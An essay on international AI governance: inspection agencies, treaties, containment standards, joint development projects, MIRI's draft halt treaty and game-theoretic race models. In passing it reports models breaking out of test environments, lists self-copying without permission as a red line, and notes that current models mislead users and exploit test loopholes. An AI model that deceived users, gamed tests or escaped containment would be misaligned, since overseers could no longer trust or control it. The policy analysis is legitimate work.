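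Belfield expected the agency to start among American allies, without China, because of rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and fear of espionage. Such an agency could reassure Japan about a laboratory in California but would learn little about one in Hangzhou. The Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer China a way to get advanced chips, which the export controls do not, but China would have to let its rivals judge whether its AI companies were safe.

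Belfield acknowledges other drawbacks. The agreement would reward smuggling and encourage excluded countries to make their own chips. It would also allow only some states to have a powerful technology, which is what many governments complain about in the nuclear treaty. Gulf states that import many chips might resent losing them because they lack a regulator. The United Arab Emirates, one of Belfield's examples, has signed the Call, but accepting an institution's verdict would be much harder than signing a request to explore creating one.

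### Treaties that add obligations in steps

Governments may refuse inspection before they have agreed on what the inspectors should look for. They can start with a framework convention, a treaty that states broad aims and commits them to keep meeting, and add protocols with specific duties as agreement grows. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to little more than research and cooperation, and two years later the Montreal Protocol limited ozone-depleting chemicals.

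Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention for AI in 2024 through CIGI, a Canadian think tank. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes how the convention would divide models by risk. Only a joint international laboratory could develop a model whose risk was above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate means of control existed.

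Limits expressed in words will not become obsolete when algorithms improve. But two governments can both promise to avoid unacceptable risk and then disagree about every actual model, so nearly all the difficult bargaining would move into the protocols. In another proposal that Maas and Villalobos review, Whitfield would follow the convention with a protocol containing the first enforceable rules, and add an authority with powers of inspection, particularly over military AI. Military AI seems an unpromising place to begin, since armed forces are probably the last institutions that would admit foreign inspectors.

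Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would set in advance a compute threshold above which a model triggers audits. The audits would cover the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee them and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments could use the existing testing network instead of founding a new organisation, but they would have to give it the power to pause development, which it has never had.

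Even the best-equipped member of that network, Britain's AISI, depends on the US government's permission for early access to American models. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American laboratories from giving it that access. Under the treaty, no single government could lawfully reimpose the block while it remained a party.

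The power to pause would also depend on immature tests. AISI wrote in 2024 that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's observation that a model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology probably cannot help a novice make a weapon, but one that answers them well may or may not be able to. Righetti would therefore run more realistic tests, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, so that a worrying result would convince a minister that a pause was justified.

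Miotti and Wasil, also in the same review, would instead make developers produce evidence that their models are safe. This choice matters because many test results will be inconclusive. In those cases, development continues if auditors must prove danger but stops if the company must prove safety. A treaty that didn't specify who must prove what would invite a dispute over the first model with inconclusive results. Audits of security and governance would run into this problem less often, because an auditor can find out whether a company's monitors were switched on without knowing everything the model could do.

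### Containment standards and an incident registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body with a narrower task. According to CNA, the body would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also want frontier models to be under independent oversight and, at first, air-gapped, meaning disconnected from outside networks. They want developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on the rest.

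An air gap is much easier to check than a model's intentions. It would have stopped the Anthropic and Meta break-ins, but it would also have ruled out AISI's July test, which needed internet access. A workable standard would have to specify when such tests are allowed and who must watch them.

*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the scientists' letter as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", so the scientists do not present every incident as proof of a new kind of danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential threat. He and the signatories hold similar views on the causes, and someone who blames bad engineering has good reason to want engineering standards.

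LeCun's view does weaken the case for making the standards international, since national regulators already inspect bridges and aircraft, which don't threaten civilisation. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, although Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signed the Call. The case for making the registry international is stronger, because a developer in Seoul that used the same testing supplier as Anthropic could not learn from a confidential report to a regulator in California.

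### How quickly governments could found an agency

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, regards the effort as a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says Europe and the United States could already enforce the AI Act and the laws against hacking. He thinks prison sentences for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour. He may well be right about enforcement, but governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate an agreement.

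The history of the IAEA supports his point about time. As Maas and Villalobos recount, the agency adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, four years after its founding. It took a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only with the treaty of 1968, and the Additional Protocol came 40 years after the agency's founding.

Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build, and argues that each step would create pressure for the next. Progress has been slow since September 2024, when he wrote that he expected testing to begin in earnest with GPT-5, Claude 4 and other models of that generation. Developers have since replaced those models. Governments have set up a testing network and held a series of summits, but no international agency monitors compliance.

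Some institutions have started much faster. Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency about a year after the embargo of October 1973. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its brief on AI safety and loss of human control 13 months after the resolution that created the panel. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the brief came out alongside the Call for Control.

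Neither body carries out unannounced inspections. One inspectorate did start quickly. The Security Council ordered Iraq's disarmament in April 1991, and inspectors were working there within two months, but Iraq had just lost a war and could hardly refuse. Without such a defeat, governments could probably set up a registry and write containment standards within a year or two, but a right to inspect would take much longer to negotiate.

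### Who might capture the agency

An agency could also come to serve the companies it was supposed to check. It would need people who understand frontier models, and many such people work for the developers or hope to. Howard, a critic cited in Maas and Villalobos' review, fears that central control over access to frontier AI would entrench laboratories that are already powerful, while criminals willing to steal models would ignore it.

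The IAEA's double mandate also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that is supposed to spread a technology has a motive to overlook its faults. The United States had this problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. But the promise of help attracts countries without frontier developers, so an AI agency that dropped it could lose many of its members. Separate departments for promotion and oversight within one agency might be a tolerable compromise.

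Funders could also gain influence over the agency. Chowdhury proposed that all companies working on generative AI should unconditionally fund a global body with the power to make binding decisions and even halt the use of a model. Unconditional payments from every company would keep any single one from using its money to win favourable treatment, but they would not help much if the whole industry wanted the same thing. Governments could pay instead, as they do for the IAEA, though the largest contributors could then threaten to withhold their share.

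A public incident registry would be a useful protection whoever funded the agency. Journalists and rival companies could compare the agency's findings with what they knew, and if the agency had approved a test environment shortly before a model escaped from it, it would have to explain its approval.

### Rules that age

Most of these proposals use compute thresholds, but the proposed levels vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues list suggestions of 10^21 training operations (Miotti and Wasil), 10^24 (Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent story, took about 2 × 10^21 operations, so the strictest limit would have covered it. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much and would have exceeded all three. Setting the threshold low burdens harmless models now, but a high threshold will miss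 dangerous models later, as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

The usual proposal is to revise the compute threshold regularly. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would have its parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and Heim and Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think a review might be necessary every couple of months. Governments cannot ratify a new treaty that often, so they would have to let a technical body change the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues point to three precedents for such delegation: the EU AI Act, an executive order by President Biden, and a Californian bill. Only the EU AI Act is in force, because California's governor vetoed the bill and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

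The Montreal Protocol is an international precedent for tightening rules without a new round of ratification. A two-thirds majority of its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds even those that voted against it. Governments accepted this for refrigerants and spray cans, but they would find it much harder to accept for a technology on which they think their military power depends. Containment rules would need revising less often, because a requirement to disconnect a test environment from the internet applies to a model of any size.

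## The case for building the most advanced AI jointly, or halting it by treaty

Even if an international agency made every frontier company contain its tests, the companies would still be racing to build a stronger model. Some people think this race is the main danger. Suppose several national projects are close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. A project that stops for six months to investigate a worrying result may lose to one that carries on, and its government knows this when it decides how strictly to apply its own rules. On this view, regulating rival projects is not enough, because the rivalry gives everyone a reason to weaken the rules.

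Some people who accept this premise want governments to merge the rival projects, so that the remaining project can slow down without losing to anyone. Others want a treaty that stops all the projects until somebody knows how to build such a system safely. The plans overlap, because a joint project ends the race only if its members also stop everyone outside it.

### A laboratory like CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states. They pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the council. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has long wanted AI developers to work together in a similar way. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other big company agreed to one. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he answered "I think so" and said he had always dreamed of scientific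 collaboration as developers approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do essentially all the mental work people do.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a "CERN for AI" could lend computing power to any large research project, or work only on public goods such as clean energy and medicine. It could also take over much of frontier development, which governments might find easier to keep safe and secure in one institution than in many. In that case it could hardly publish its results as CERN does, because, unlike findings in particle physics, they could help someone attack a power grid.

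The most developed European plan is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, from early 2025. EU and neighbouring states would control the institution together with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and two expert boards would oversee its mission and its decisions to scale up or release systems. It would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. The EU's existing "AI factories" are much smaller, and each can spend at most €400 million on computing. That is enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while private companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

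This institution would not bind non-members, so American and Chinese companies could carry on as before. The same is true of a 2025 plan by Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that "bridge powers", mid-sized states outside the two leaders, could build frontier models together. The Paris Peace Forum's summary (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. A joint laboratory might well make its members less dependent on American models, but it would also add another competitor, which is a drawback for anyone who sees the race itself as the danger.

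*A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026), an essay by one of the drafters of a campaign for AI "red lines", complains that people use "CERN for AI" to mean three different things: a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause, a new laboratory that tries to catch up, and a research centre with no power over anyone. The essayist thinks only the merger would do much for safety, and that it won't happen because the companies' leaders have too much ego. A new laboratory is politically realistic but would probably stay two or three generations behind. That seems right about safety, but many Europeans want the laboratory for economic reasons, which this criticism doesn't address.

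### A company like Intelsat

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded it in 1964. Forethought, a research organisation, considers Intelsat a useful complement to the CERN model because satellites, like AI, were mainly a commercial technology with strategic importance, but it does not consider Intelsat a clearly better model. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used, and in return they received a share of the profits and free access to the inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

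Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. For fourteen kinds of important decisions, it needed another 12.5% of the vote, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. If they still refused after 60 days on matters such as the budget or launches, the United States needed only another 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay decisions on those matters but not block them permanently.

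Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. America's allies had accepted its majority of the votes partly because the founding agreements were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped America's vote at 40%. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later eroded Intelsat's position, and it became a private company in 2001.

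Forethought based a tentative design on this history in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine countries would found "Intelsat for AGI": the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. Companies and other governments could buy the remaining 23%, but only governments would vote.

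A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training everywhere else.

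A country that stayed out but stopped its frontier training would be in good standing. It would receive its shares, cheap access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that kept training would lose all AI-related trade. China could join later, but Forethought doubts that the United States would accept it as a founder. If China refused to join or to stop training, the race would continue between two larger teams.

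### A single global laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues' 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would, in theory, avoid that outcome. Participating governments would ban AI development above an agreed amount of computing, except in one secure laboratory they ran jointly. The CIGI framework convention would give its joint laboratory a similar monopoly on the riskiest models. Belfield also favours joint development, but through a US-led partnership of allies and companies.

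| Model | Who owns the systems | Who decides | How members share the benefits | What outsiders give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European CERN for AI | A public European institution | Member states, with advice from two expert boards | Research, licences and computing power for members and partner companies | Nothing |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Members, according to investment | Weighted votes; the United States needs allies for important decisions | Satellite service, profits and technical data | Nothing, though members gave up rival systems |
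| Intelsat for AGI | Shareholders, with 52% for the United States | Weighted votes; major decisions need two thirds | Profits for shareholders; shares and cheap access for countries in good standing | Frontier training, or else AI-related trade |
| Single global laboratory | Participating governments | Participating governments, by rules they would have to negotiate | Safe applications for all countries | All development above the agreed limit |

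### Power, security and speed

A monopoly on the most powerful AI would be tempting to seize. Forethought worries most about the country with the majority, so its design gives the leaders of every founding member kill switches for the project's data centres. It would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

These safeguards look weakest at the moment they would matter. Running the model requires reassembling its weights, and half the data centres would be in the United States. A government willing to betray its allies might copy the model before they could use their switches. The Intelsat precedent is only partly reassuring. The United States gave up its majority in 1973, but satellites had not made it powerful enough to ignore its partners. In Forethought's design, the permanent rules could come as late as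 five years after AGI.

Supporters can reply that the alternatives concentrate power too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that one to ten people might control superintelligence if a private company builds it first. Eight allied governments with staff inside the project would be an imperfect check on the ninth, but a better one than a company's board.

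A joint project is harder to defend on security grounds. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading beyond a multinational project. Forethought accepts that more participants make secrets harder to protect. Klaus Fuchs, for example, who passed secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, had come to Los Alamos with the British delegation. But spies can already target several frontier companies, and one well-guarded project with government help might leak less than all of them combined.

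Critics also expect a committee of governments to be slow, and a slow project could fall behind a rival that stayed outside. Intelsat reached global coverage in five years, which suggests that a joint project can move quickly if one company manages the work and a majority can settle routine questions. But the speed of Forethought's project should worry its own supporters, because paying for much larger training runs would bring AGI closer. Forethought accepts this in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project pause for a few months at dangerous moments, which makes sense only if a few months would be long enough.

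### The MIRI draft agreement, article by article

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They don't think anyone knows how to make such a system safe, whether in a joint or a national project, so they would stop development altogether, potentially for decades. They published a full draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 condenses the treaty's fifteen articles.

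Article I forbids governments to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that capability, the treaty treats any unauthorised work beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Article III creates an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. They must agree on every decision, though they can admit other members. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, tests models and updates the technical limits. Its director-general can tighten those limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

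Article IV sets the limits on training:

- Up to 10^22 operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it must report its code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Above 10^24, governments ban training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

People may keep using existing models but may not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. The ban would cover models well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

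Under Article V, governments have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision the treaty uses as its measure. It runs about twice as fast at a lower precision that developers can use for training, but a realistic training run keeps it busy only about half the time. These factors cancel out, so 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 operations in a little over seven days, but 10^24 only after two years. A small hidden cluster could therefore do permitted training quite easily but banned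 training only very slowly.

Articles VI and VII put chip factories and chip use under monitoring. The Council could cap the number of new AI chips, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

Article VIII restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. The technical body would either supervise or ban work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on better AI chips. Governments could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

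They think the treaty would fail without this article, because the computing power needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could train it in nine days. Some advances come faster, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was by itself equal to about two years of progress.

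Articles IX and X cover checks on researchers, protection for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Under Article XI, a government accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. Article XII permits sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against facilities developing superintelligence. Article XIII lets the technical body test permitted models to see whether the limits are still low enough.

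Under Article XIV, the United States and China can amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, although all parties attend a review conference every three years. Article XV requires a year's notice from any country that wants to leave. The country must also give up its larger chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, so it cannot legally leave with the means to race for advanced AI.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It gave every country a vote in an annual conference and created a 15-member council, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. That would be fairer to other countries, but the later draft gives the two leading AI powers more reason to join, since neither could be outvoted.

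The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers have years of proven success and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project, so the halt would end in something like joint development. They might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Because the Council acts only by consensus, either Washington or Beijing could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to resume development.

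MIRI imagines governments agreeing to all this in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open communication channels and tell each other about major training runs, and then negotiate limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of those early steps, though neither presented it as a step towards a halt.

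### A compute cap and a list of red lines

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a simpler ban. It also starts at 10^24 operations, and developers of models above 10^21 would have to prove that they follow safety rules. Unlike MIRI's draft, it prohibits possessing and using models above the cap as well as training them. Governments would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which was already in use.

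Miotti would lower the cap as algorithms improve, and proposed no general ban on research. This avoids broad restrictions on scientists but makes the cap harder to enforce every year, because it must cover smaller and smaller computers. Governments would later negotiate the creation of an agency that could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Because the agency would also do the research, it would be judging its own work.

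The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, would leave most development alone. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban specific uses of AI and specific behaviours by AI systems. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) describes these red lines as narrow prohibitions rather than a blanket moratorium. The organisers leave the exact list to scientists and diplomats, but their examples of uses to ban include mass surveillance and giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Their examples of behaviours to ban include an AI system helping people make weapons of mass destruction or copying itself without human permission.

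Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have no such agreement. Red lines are easier to support than a halt because most companies could obey them and keep working. The organisers also say the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their workshops. But several of the red lines are vague. Chatbots already give some help to people studying dangerous biology, so negotiators would have to decide how much help to allow.

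Another example would forbid systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a company could still authorise its models to design their successors. A ban on behaviour can also come too late, because a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they chose to limit computing power because governments can measure it before training.

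### Would superintelligence probably be catastrophic?

The case for a halt starts from developers' limited control over the models they train. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, rather than on instructions engineers write line by line. Nobody can read the model's goals from these numbers or edit them to give it better ones. Developers have not managed to stop current models from misleading users or exploiting loopholes in tests. Scher and colleagues argue that controlling a system much smarter than its makers will be harder, and that people may not survive a failed first attempt.

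The best reply is that all this makes the outcome uncertain but doesn't make catastrophe likely. Cheating on a test shows that a model's training went wrong, but not that a stronger model would try to get rid of people, and developers may learn enough from each generation to correct the next. The experts whom Scher and colleagues cite are mostly less pessimistic than they are. In 2023, Bengio gave a 20% chance of catastrophe. In a survey the same year, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put the chance lower.

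Scher and colleagues answer that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify a halt. Nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a strong answer, but it changes the argument. Almost any sacrifice would be justified to avoid a nearly certain catastrophe, whereas at 10% governments have to weigh the harms and risks of the halt itself, such as delayed medical discoveries and the chance that a strike on a suspected data centre starts a war.

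### Would anything less be enough?

Scher and colleagues reject the milder options. Regulators cannot require a safe superintelligence if nobody knows how to build one. Waiting for clear warning signs is risky because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Better defences may come too late against weapons that favour the attacker, such as biological weapons. Some companies hope that AI will solve alignment, but early systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy for the job.

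Each of these arguments shows that a milder measure might fail, but a halt might fail too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. A government could reasonably choose an extendable five-year pause over a treaty with no end date. Scher and colleagues reply that alignment may be very hard, and that leaders could still end a long halt early. Under their proposed rules, though, Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to end it.

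Enforcing the halt would also require an intrusive state, with inspectors in data centres and officials tracking where AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny. Even if they are right, a shorter or narrower measure could avoid some of this intrusion.

The draft is also becoming outdated. It allows people to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Developers have since released far stronger models, and the longer a treaty takes, the more models people could lawfully keep using under it. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments must also control what people do with it, which would require more invasive monitoring than their draft includes. Supporters of the halt can fairly call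 this a reason to hurry, but it also means the existing text may no longer be enough to achieve its purpose.

### Would states that believed this comply?

MIRI argues that self-interest would do much to keep countries to an agreement, because a superintelligence that escapes control would kill its makers along with everyone else. A leader who was sure of that would have no reason to build one secretly.

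Leaders who are less sure that superintelligence would end in catastrophe might cheat on a treaty. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *W* what a leader expects to gain if superintelligence goes well, and *L* the loss if it does not. Secretly building it while others keep the treaty looks worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pL*. When *p* is 90%, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss. When *p* is 10%, the gain only has to be more than a ninth of the loss, and a leader who expected to lose a war or be overthrown might well think it was. So a 10% risk, though enough to justify a treaty, may not stop states from breaking it.

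The organisers of the Global Call cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, as proof that rivals can ban a terrible technology. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, even though a plague could have spread to its own people. Unlike the convention, MIRI's draft treaty would provide for many inspectors, so hiding a large training run would be much riskier than hiding a weapons laboratory was for the Soviet Union. Research would be easier to hide. Scher and colleagues concede that looking for a different route to machine intelligence might need only a few scientists and ordinary computers.

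## Whether competition between countries undermines national rules

A leader who might cheat on a treaty would face a similar temptation to relax national rules if there were no treaty. Safety rules take time and money to follow, and a government that fears falling behind may weaken its rules, postpone them or never propose them. Supporters of purely national rules think a country can regulate its own companies without serious disadvantage, whatever others do, but many people who want an international agreement expect rivalry to weaken those rules.

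Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, writes in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express) that a laboratory may help its competitors if it delays a product, spends heavily on safety or withholds a powerful capability. A national law can largely solve this problem among the companies it covers, because it burdens all of them. Reddy sees the same logic between countries, but no government can impose a common rule on both the United States and China.

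*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that how much competition between countries matters depends on what the rules cover. If France protects its citizens' privacy, the French benefit even if America does not do the same. But if France restricts how its companies develop a technology with military uses, a country that cuts corners may gain power over France. The paper compares restricting only one's own country to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring world peace. The race argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a national limit on training than to a national rule about labelling generated images.

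### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two states each choose to develop AI carefully or fast. Being ahead is worth 6 to a state, being level is worth 3, and being behind is worth 0. An accident costs each state *L*, whoever causes it. Its probability is 0.1 if both are careful, 0.3 if one is fast and 0.5 if both are. With *L* = 10, a state can expect these results:

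| Its own choice | If the other is careful | If the other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Fast | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

Going fast gives a state a better result in both columns, so both states go fast and end at −2, although each would have got 2 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments can fully understand the danger and still race, and a promise to be careful won't help unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

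Whatever the other state does, switching from careful to fast improves a state's position by 3 and raises the probability of an accident by 0.2. A state therefore gains from going fast only if the added expected loss, 0.2*L*, is less than 3, which means *L* is below 15. Above 15, each state does better by being careful, even without an agreement. With *L* = 20, for example, a state that goes fast against a careful rival gets 0, but it would get 1 by being careful.

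So the need for an agreement depends partly on what governments believe about the danger, and they have to share that belief. If one government estimates its loss from an accident at 10 and the other at 20, the first goes fast and the second stays careful. The careful state falls behind and still faces a 30% chance of an accident. A scientific panel or a joint test that both governments trust could change this outcome before either signs an agreement. But *L* includes only a state's own losses, so two well-informed governments could still race and put a third country at risk.

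A small change to the numbers changes the problem. Suppose one fast state is nearly as dangerous as two, so that the probability of an accident is 0.4 when only one is fast. With *L* = 20, a state facing a careful rival gets 1 from care and −2 from speed. Facing a fast rival, it gets −8 from care and −7 from speed. Each state now does best by matching the other. An agreement to be careful would need much less enforcement, because neither state would gain by breaking it while it believed the other was keeping it.

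### What formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the AI. If the winner chose safety *s*, its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. The teams' "enmity", *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding, to 1, where it minds that as much as a disaster.

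When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the benefit of a slightly better chance of winning equals the added risk of disaster after a win. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), disaster occurs half the time with two teams and 80% of the time with five. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, they take full precautions.

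A race can become more dangerous when rivals know each other's skill. If the two hostile teams can see how skilled both are, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states and found that they compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability and harder when they discover they are close. The model also showed that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. Governments should therefore be more cautious about sharing capability scores than about sharing evidence of danger, since such evidence makes care more attractive in the worked example.

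A state that is behind its rivals does not necessarily risk deploying unsafe technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, finds that a weak state that is behind holds back until it catches up, and that a stronger one does the same if the rivalry is only moderate.

These older models say little about how rivals might restrain each other over time. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment and watch each other do so. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. Let *λ* be the rate of disaster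 that sums up the danger of racing forever. The outcome depends on where *λ* falls:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or pacing can last.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but constant racing cannot.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so the firms can sustain restraint at a lower level of danger. The middle range resembles the altered example, in which each state copies the other.

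This result changes if firms can hide new capabilities for a time. Pacing in the middle range then lasts only if rivals learn of these capabilities soon enough, and with any delay, mutual racing can persist too, however great the danger. Trust also matters in another Fudenberg and Koh model, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), in which a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm that strongly suspects its rival will never stop has no reason to stop first, and below a certain level of trust every equilibrium ends in disaster.

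Fudenberg and Koh designed both models for companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies in the models know how dangerous the technology is, while governments disagree about it. The models also leave out elections, armies and allies. They can therefore show which conditions favour restraint, but not whether the two countries meet them.

People may weigh danger less calmly than the firms in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and analysed the decisions of 338 participants. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but raised that player's risk of a setback. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was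 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and there was weaker evidence that being ahead made them more careful.

This gives some reason to doubt that better evidence of danger will be enough. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect of the opponent's behaviour only after their original predictions had failed, and each player risked only a setback to themselves, not a shared catastrophe. The players were also volunteers in a short game, with no advisers and no voters to answer to.

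### Whether the two countries are racing

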